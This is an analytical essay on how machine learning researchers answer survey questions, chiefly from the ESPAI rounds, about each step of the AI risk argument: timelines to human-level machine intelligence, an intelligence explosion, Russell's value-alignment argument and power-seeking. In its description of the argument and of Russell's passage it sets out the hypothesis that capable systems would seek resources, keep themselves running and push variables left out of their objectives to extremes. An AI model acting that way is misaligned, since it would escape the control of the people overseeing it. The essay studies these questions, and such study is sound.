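# How machine learning researchers answer survey questions about the separate premises of the AI risk argument

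## The steps of the argument and the surveys that ask about them

The AI risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, possibly including human extinction, even if nobody wants it to. The argument has several steps, and people who doubt the conclusion may doubt different steps. Some think machines will not match human ability in all areas for centuries, if ever. Others think machines will do so fairly soon, but that engineers will make them safe along the way. Several teams have surveyed machine learning researchers, who build these systems, about the future of AI. A few of those surveys include premise questions, which are about one step of the argument rather than the overall chance of disaster.

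The fullest set of questions about these steps comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts ran it with various collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept most of the questions the same.

### Six claims

Different writers divide the argument differently. Six claims cover the ground that the surveys test:

1. Machines can surpass people at every task. ESPAI's term for machines that do this, and do it more cheaply, is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).
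2. Progress may then accelerate sharply. Once AI systems do most research, including research on AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The usual name for this feedback loop is an intelligence explosion.
3. The objectives of these machines may not match human values, which are hard to specify. Making the two match is the value alignment problem.
4. Capable systems will tend to seek power. Money, computing hardware, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system built for some quite different purpose would still do better by acquiring them.
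5. People may lose control of such systems, so that nobody can correct or stop them, and the result could be catastrophic.
6. The problem deserves work now, before the dangerous systems exist.

This particular route to disaster requires superhuman ability, mismatched objectives, power-seeking and loss of control. It does not require acceleration, since a slow transition could also go badly, but a fast one leaves less time to notice a mistake and fix it. The claim that people should work on the problem now is advice, and it does not follow automatically from the predictions. Someone could accept every prediction and still think that research today is premature, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. It is also possible to think catastrophe very unlikely and want the research anyway, since even a small chance of extinction is worth some effort.

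Public discussion often skips these steps and focuses on p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. Readers cannot tell from that number which step a sceptic rejects, because very different beliefs can produce the same figure. Suppose two researchers each give a probability to every step, assuming that the earlier steps hold. The first is nearly sure that machines will surpass people (95%) but puts only 10% on a serious mismatch of objectives, then 75% on power-seeking and 70% on loss of control. The product is about 5%. The second puts 10% on machines ever surpassing people, then 90%, 80% and 70% on the remaining steps, which also gives about 5%. Evidence that alignment is harder than it looks should change the first researcher's estimate a lot and the second's hardly at all. An estimate of p(doom) can also include disasters unrelated to the argument.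 Someone who finds the idea of power-seeking machines absurd might still say 5% because terrorists could use AI to design a virus. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the median answer to ESPAI's most general extinction question was 5%, which any of these people could have given.

In principle, premise questions can do better. The table pairs each claim with the ESPAI questions that bear on it most directly. The counts come from AI Impacts and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. "Russell's argument" is a short statement of the value alignment problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014. Respondents read it before answering three of the questions.

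| Claim | What respondents had to judge | Published rounds | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surpassing people | When HLMI will be feasible | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 1,714 |
| Surpassing people | When machines could do every occupation | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 774 |
| Acceleration | Whether the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 299 |
| Acceleration | Chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 298 |
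| Acceleration | Chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 282 |
| Objectives | Whether Russell's argument points at an important problem | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 1,322 |
| Objectives | How hard that problem is compared with others in AI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 1,274 |
| Objectives | How much concern a catastrophe from badly set goals deserves | 2023 | about 1,345 |
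| Power-seeking | Chance that some leading AI systems in 2043 will take actions to attain power | 2023 | about 650 |
| Loss of control | Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 2022, 2023 | 661 |
| Loss of control | How much concern is due to powerful AI with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions | 2023 | about 1,345 |
| Work now | How valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 1,321 |
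| Work now | How much society should prioritise AI safety research | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 1,329 |

The surveys include three questions specifically about acceleration but only one direct question about power-seeking, arguably the most contested step. That question appeared in one round, as an item in a list of eleven traits. Some of the other questions combine several claims but allow only one answer. Russell's argument includes both machines acquiring resources and mismatched objectives, so a respondent who calls the problem important may have either in mind. The control question likewise combines the loss of control with its worst consequence, so a researcher who expects people to lose control but avoid that consequence has to give it a low probability.

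Two of the three acceleration questions begin with an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, which helps to separate the steps. A researcher who thinks HLMI is centuries away can therefore still say what would happen next. The extinction questions have no such instruction, so doubts about the first claim can lower those answers.

### Who answers, and why so few see each question

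AI Impacts selects researchers for ESPAI by where they have published. For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses. This round had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

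The 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), emailed everyone from the six venues whose address it could find, and reached 18,459 working accounts. Of these people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question between 11 and 24 October 2023. The wider pool does not seem to have changed the results by itself. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the new venues and found similar opinions, with HLMI dates only about three months apart.

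The organisers tried to attract people with no particular interest in AI risk. In 2023 they offered $50, after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Opinion can still affect who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the framing of the questions and declined to participate.

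Each respondent sees only part of the survey. At each stage, the software randomly gives them one question, or one wording of a question. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the survey. This lets the organisers cover many more topics while keeping the survey to about 15 minutes. They can also give different wordings to different random groups to test for framing effects, where a change of wording that should make no logical difference changes the answers.

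The number of people who answer a given question can be small. In 2023 AI Impacts sent only some respondents to the intelligence explosion topic and then split them among three questions, so a survey of 2,778 people produced 299 judgements of the explosion argument. On average, 96% of the respondents who saw one of the ordinary opinion questions answered it, so some readers are mistaken in taking numbers like that as a sign that people skipped the awkward questions.

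Since chance decides who sees what, even a small group is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. It is just a noisier one. With 299 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points either way; with 1,322 answers the margin is under three. (Neither margin covers any difference between the people who took the survey and the people who ignored it.)

The published percentages for different claims also come largely from different people, which is a bigger problem for finding where agreement drops. They can't show how a typical researcher would answer each step of the argument in turn. AI Impacts describes the random draws as uncorrelated with one another. If so, only about 140 people in 2023 would have judged both the explosion argument and Russell's argument.

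### The publication record

The results have tended to come out slowly. The 2016 answers appeared online in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers as a preprint about three months after the survey closed. The journal version, which covers the answers from both 2022 and 2023, followed in October 2025.

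No results from the 2024 ESPAI round, and no later round, had come to light by early December 2026. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked on an online forum for anything more recent than the published rounds, and Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results should be out soon. On 31 October her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon", and in May 2026 that FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature from April 2026, still used the 2023 date for HLMI. The latest public ESPAI answers are therefore three years old and record what researchers thought less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

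*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. It is unclear whether this survey is connected with ESPAI. The nearest ESPAI figure is from 2023, when 35% of 675 respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The wordings differ too much for the two numbers to show a trend. Neither number shows which claims respondents accept, since people who want to slow down could just as easily be worried about misinformation or lost jobs as about power-seeking machines.

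### When machines could do everything better

ESPAI has its longest series of data on the first claim. It defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the 2023 wording, respondents should also ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues adapted the definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had required only that a machine carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

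Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, for example the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. The year at which the average reaches 10% changed less. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023.

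The 2047 date for HLMI is the year by which the probabilities that respondents gave average one half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a median estimate, which could be misread as meaning that half of the researchers expect HLMI before then. The average could come from researchers who are all unsure, or from equal numbers who are confident that HLMI will arrive by then and confident that it won't. Individual forecasts vary widely. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an aggregate date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North America, and a significant gap in the same direction appeared again in 2022 and 2023. A few people wrote "never", which the analysts of the 2023 data entered as 100 million years.

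On these numbers, researchers taken together treat the first claim as a real possibility within a working lifetime. But that conclusion depends on the word "task". In 2023, a separate random group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds nearly the same, and their aggregate 50% date was 2116. A gap of more than sixty years between the two wordings appears in all three published rounds, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

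## Will AI research by AI cause an intelligence explosion?

The second claim in the risk argument is that AI systems could start an intelligence explosion by doing the research that improves AI. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1966.

A feedback loop like this need not cause an explosion, so a researcher can accept that the loop exists and still doubt the explosion. Better researchers work faster, but people tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each one after it takes 20% less time than the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster in about four and a half years. If each improvement takes only 10% less time than the last, the same speed-up takes nine years. If growing difficulty cancels out the gain, every improvement takes a year and progress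 doesn't accelerate.

### The argument as ESPAI words it

ESPAI presents the argument to respondents in two sentences. The first is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The second is that in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents then choose one of five probability ranges for the argument being "broadly correct".

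The question asks how likely the acceleration is if AI does nearly all research and development, in every field and not only in AI. Someone who thinks AI will never do most research can therefore consistently answer "quite likely". It's hard to know whether respondents separated this question from whether AI will ever do that much research. Some who answered "quite unlikely" may just have found the condition far-fetched.

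The consequent combines a weak claim with a strong one. Few people would deny that better AI, if it were doing the research, would speed research up somewhat. The tenfold figure and the five-year limit are much more contentious, but respondents can give only one answer for all of it, which makes this a bundled question. The word "could" also makes the question ambiguous. Someone might be 90% sure that such a loop could produce a tenfold speed-up but only 10% sure that it would, and could reasonably give either number as an answer.

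In 2023, 299 people answered. The table shows their answers alongside those from the earlier rounds, which come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
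| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

(In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues give figures that differ from these by one point in two rows.)

The median answer is "about even chance" in every round, but respondents are spread across the whole scale. Firm rejection is more common than firm acceptance. In 2023, 23% chose the lowest band and 9% chose the highest.

The answers have also barely changed. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average was about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. The share of answers in individual bands changed more, but the samples are small enough for chance to explain most of that. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the aggregate date for HLMI came forward by 13 years, but researchers apparently didn't change their minds about what would happen after it arrived.

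In the 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues, an appendix chart of these figures reverses the questionnaire's percentage ranges, pairing "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%. Going by the chart's percentages, 47% of respondents in 2023 gave the argument a better than 60% chance, but the correct figure is 29%. The caption also starts the five years at the arrival of HLMI, which the question does not mention.

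### Within two years, or within thirty

For the other two questions, respondents make forecasts rather than judge an argument. They assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then estimate the chance of a particular development within two years and within thirty years of its arrival.

In 2023, one group of 298 people estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. Their median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Another group, of 282, estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". Their medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The two-year median was also 10% in 2016 and 2022, while the thirty-year median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022.

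Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In 2016, the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) for the probability of a dramatic speed-up within two years was 5% to 50%. So at least a quarter of respondents gave it a probability of 50% or more, and at least another quarter gave it 5% or less. For vastly better machines within two years, the range was 1% to 25%. Grace and colleagues published no ranges for the thirty-year answers.

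On these numbers, the typical respondent thinks technological progress will probably become dramatically faster within three decades of HLMI, but probably not within the first two years. Summaries of the survey can easily omit one of these findings. Grace and colleagues described explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable" in 2016, but they cited only the two-year figures for it. In the later article they considered all three questions together and concluded that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. That seems fair if "explosion" means something that happens within a few years.

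The thirty-year answers support the feedback argument less than they seem to. A rate of progress that grows by 8% a year will be ten times higher after thirty years, and a respondent could expect that simply because machines are useful. For the rate to increase tenfold in two years, it would have to more than triple each year. Only the two-year increase would leave people little time to notice and fix mistakes.

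Respondents give lower probabilities to vastly better machines than to a dramatic speed-up. This is a little surprising, because machines count as vastly better under the question's wording if they are vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A system no more capable than HLMI that ran at a thousandth of the cost should therefore qualify. Perhaps respondents overlooked the part about cost and imagined something far beyond human intellect. Or perhaps they think that millions of slightly superhuman researchers could transform technology without any of them being vastly better than a person, which would be a coherent view.

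The forecasts roughly fit the answers about the argument, which used a five-year window. The median forecasts of 20% at two years and 80% at thirty limit the possible figure for five years without fixing it. A straight line between them gives 26%. If the chance instead rises by an equal amount each time the number of years doubles, so that most of the increase comes early, the figure is 40%. The median answer about the argument is in the 41–60% band, so the first figure is below that band and the second is just below it.

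The word "could" might explain the gap, because it makes the argument easier to accept than a forecast. The two questions also have different starting points. AI systems might do nearly all research well before they can do every other job. They might also do so only years after HLMI becomes feasible, because the definition of HLMI doesn't require adoption. But different people answered the two questions, and the gap is too small to need much explanation.

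None of the three questions measures belief in the antecedent. ESPAI measures that separately by asking when particular occupations, including "AI researcher", could be fully automated. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimates in 2016 were 80 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimate moved about 22 years earlier, give or take 13, among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the years.

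The 2023 round also covered 39 specific tasks. One was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human help. Grace and colleagues found that it was one of only six tasks that respondents as a group gave AI less than a 50% chance of managing within ten years. Much of the doubt in 2023 about a near-term intelligence explosion may therefore have been doubt that AI would soon be doing the research.

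### Newer surveys and interviews

ESPAI's 2024 answers are still unpublished, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from studies that are much smaller or that address the question indirectly.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and published it soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Eight of the 18 participants were experts on forecasting AI. Of these, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done research in machine learning. The other ten participants were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments but no special knowledge of AI.

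Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. For example, doubling the hardware and halving the computing power the algorithms need is a fourfold gain. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

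Participants then had to suppose that various things had already happened. If AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' median moved most of the way to the experts', which stayed about the same. When the experts supposed instead that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they thought the acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

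That last condition is close to the "if" part of ESPAI's argument, at least for AI research. The eight participants seem to have doubted mainly that AI would replace researchers in time, and to have had less doubt about what would follow if it did. But the sample is very small, and METR warns that it does not represent AI experts in general and that some participants may have understood the concepts differently. A threefold acceleration in AI is also a weaker claim than a tenfold acceleration in all technology.

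The pilot also covered whether acceleration would lead to upheaval, which ESPAI's explosion questions leave out. Participants estimated the chance of several extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hinder such upheaval.

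The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The November and December 2025 round covered AI research and development. The highlights, which the institute published in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, include no probability of an intelligence explosion, only forecasts of developments that might accompany one. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies worth $10 billion or more would have five or fewer full-time employees.

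The panel also forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This suggests that the panel tended to underestimate one of the abilities that the feedback loop depends on, though the test was too small (five problems solved out of 15) to show five years of progress in a few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar underestimates on three earlier benchmarks.

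In an earlier LEAP result, reported in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, but it also writes prize-worthy novels, finds cures for cancer and outcompetes every software engineer, so the figure doesn't measure views about research alone. A commenter on the announcement has also argued that it misreports the answers to this question.

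Interviews are better than surveys at showing why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. Seven were research scientists at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven through papers on self-improving AI or related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Many of the interviewees had thought about the subject for years, whereas only about 8% of respondents in ESPAI's 2023 round said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

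Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, without ESPAI's tenfold threshold or deadline, which may partly explain why agreement appears much stronger than in ESPAI. Sixteen interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Here too, people seem to have found it easier to accept that AI could keep improving itself than that it would do so very quickly.

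The most common technical limit interviewees raised, in 11 interviews, was computing power. Experiments need hardware, and a cleverer researcher does not automatically have more of it. Five people mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so it is difficult to train a system to recognise one. A scientist at a leading company objected that AI already contributes to AI research and that its contribution will grow gradually, so people are wrong to imagine the feedback loop starting on a particular day.

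Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers said that, from the inside, they had seen one earlier objection after another fail. Sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate to please investors. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, with an AI system helping to classify some positions, so the exact counts are weak evidence. Field and colleagues also mention two even smaller interview studies, one by Owen with eight researchers and one by Leibowich and colleagues with five, both mainly about bottlenecks and capability forecasts.

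If researchers at companies across the field take an intelligence explosion more seriously than those at universities, ESPAI may understate how seriously the field as a whole takes it. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who took the 2023 survey and people who ignored it, and found that those who worked in industry were only 61% as common among people who took it as among people who ignored it. It's hard to guess how large the understatement is, because "industry" covers far more than a handful of leading companies.

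It helps to keep the steps apart because someone can expect very capable machines early and still doubt that they will set off an intelligence explosion. ESPAI respondents who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI relatively early, yet a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there do not think an intelligence explosion is possible, though one professor's impression is weak evidence.

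Academics may also be reluctant partly for social reasons. One doctoral student said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That risk has probably fallen since. Professors at Toronto, Berkeley and Oxford, along with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

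By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial amount of AI research, though the laboratories' documents do not show it doing nearly all of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, and their best methods for reducing ten measurable faults in small models beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a survey of Anthropic's staff by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, and over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues still described AI that builds its own successors as a possibility. Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will do the rest of AI research. The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5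 Timelines Update* (November 2026), expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The researcher Ege Erdil, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

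## Russell's argument: important, hard, and worth working on now?

The third claim in the risk argument is that machines might not do what people want. If people could be sure that machines would, the speed of progress after HLMI would matter much less. ESPAI addresses this claim with Russell's argument. Respondents say whether the argument points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. Unusually for ESPAI, the same people answer all three questions.

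### The passage

Russell wrote the passage in 2014 for "The Myth of AI", a discussion on the website Edge. He begins by saying that the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not machines becoming conscious. A decision's quality means how well its expected results score on the system's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is.

Russell sees two problems with this. The utility function may not match human values perfectly, since those are very difficult to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it succeed at its task. The task itself can be innocent, such as calculating pi or curing cancer, which are among Russell's examples in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

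Russell then makes a more technical claim. He writes that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

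ESPAI's excerpt is a little shorter than Russell's original passage, which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, quoted on its website. ESPAI cuts a clause in which Russell said that the human designer presumably specifies the utility function, and stops just before a sentence in which he warned that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity. ESPAI introduces the passage as an argument for why advanced AI "might pose a risk", but the worst outcome in the excerpt is a "highly undesirable" solution. A respondent can call that an important problem without expecting a catastrophe.

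### What happens to the variables an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the claim about *k* of *n* variables mathematically. In one of its examples, a system recommends content to users, and its designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The value of any outcome to the designer is the sum of the four. They compete for users' limited attention and for screen space, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure.

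Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The table shows some points on one route the system could take as it improves its score.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Value to designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
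| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score improves steadily throughout, but the outcome for the designer improves only until the midway point and then gets worse. The early changes help because revenue and engagement were too low. Later, raising revenue from 5 to 6 uses 11 units of the shared limit (36 minus 25), while cutting diversity from 5 to 4 frees only 9. The final step has the worst tradeoff, raising the score by 0.14 while the designer loses almost 2.

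Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. If some diversity were left, for example, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute its objective includes.

That does not always hurt the designer, as they point out. Suppose instead that the plain sum of the four amounts could not exceed 20. The system would still drive diversity and well-being to zero, but revenue and engagement would then add up to 20, the same total as with 5 of each attribute, so a designer who just adds the four together would lose nothing. The loss can grow without limit only if the designer cannot keep trading one attribute for another indefinitely and stay equally well off. The missing attributes must also be able to fall a long way. In the example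 they cannot fall below zero, so the designer ends up worse off than at the start, but the loss is limited.

The result also depends on the shared limit. If the system could raise revenue without using anything that diversity needs, it would have no reason to reduce diversity. In the example, a designer who intervened and stopped the system midway would have gained, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a designer who keeps updating the objective can benefit too.

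Other theoretical work also finds that optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer really wants, can be harmful or not, depending on the circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a proxy that tracks the real goal in ordinary conditions may stop doing so when a system optimises it hard, but that not every proxy becomes harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result that depends on how common very large errors are, where an error is a difference between the proxy and the real goal. If very large errors are rare enough, a higher proxy score still tends to mean a better outcome. If they are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

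The result most favourable to Russell's argument comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. One of the paper's examples is an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would probably cause minor problems at most, because even getting a code change accepted takes some competence. It would be dangerous if it were very good at raising its score.

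But Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective. In their model, limiting the system's abilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful. The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes. Designers can score actions instead, for example by training a system to imitate what people do. A researcher could therefore accept the mathematics and still disagree with Russell about how serious the problem is in practice.

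### How the answers changed

The 2016 figures in the next table come from the original paper by Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 and 2023 figures from AI Impacts.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
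| | Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
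| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

(In the 2016 paper, the fourth answer about importance appears as "an important problem", but the questionnaire itself had "a very important problem".)

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. 31% considered working on it more valuable than working on other problems, while 30% considered it less valuable.

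That even split is a big change from 2016. The share who said "more" or "much more" valuable, minus the share who said "less" or "much less", was about −55 points in 2016, −13 in 2022 and +1 in 2023, though the last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change had happened by the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT launched, so the excitement and alarm that followed cannot explain it. Most of the change on the other two questions also came before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who chose one of the top two answers on importance rose from 39% to 58%, and the share who thought the problem harder than others rose from 33% to 57%.

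Between 2022 and 2023, answers about importance moved towards the middle. The share of respondents choosing the top category fell from 21% to 13%, the share choosing either of the two "no" answers fell from 18% to 14%, and the share choosing "moderately important" grew. If the answers are scored from 0 to 4, the average rose from 2.0 in 2016 to 2.6 in 2022, then fell slightly to 2.5 in 2023.

The drop in the top category is probably too large to be chance, but the cause is unclear. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 made little difference to opinions where Grace and colleagues checked, but they do not say whether they checked this question. The most alarmed answers may also have become rarer in general, since the average probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9% over the same period. The unpublished 2024 answers might show whether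 the drop lasted.

### Important, but no more valuable to work on

In 2023, 54% of respondents gave one of the top two answers on importance, and 31% thought work on the problem was more valuable than other work. So at least 23% must have rated the problem that important without calling work on it more valuable, and the true figure could be much higher. There are several reasons why someone might answer that way.

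One explanation for the gap between the answers on importance and value is that the two questions set different standards. A respondent can call every open problem in AI "very important", but the problems can't all be more valuable to work on than the others. Only one of the answers about importance involves a comparison, "among the most important problems in the field", and 13% chose it. More than twice as many called work on the problem more valuable than work on other problems. Respondents could call the problem important without comparing it with others, so it isn't clear that they ranked it lower for value than for importance.

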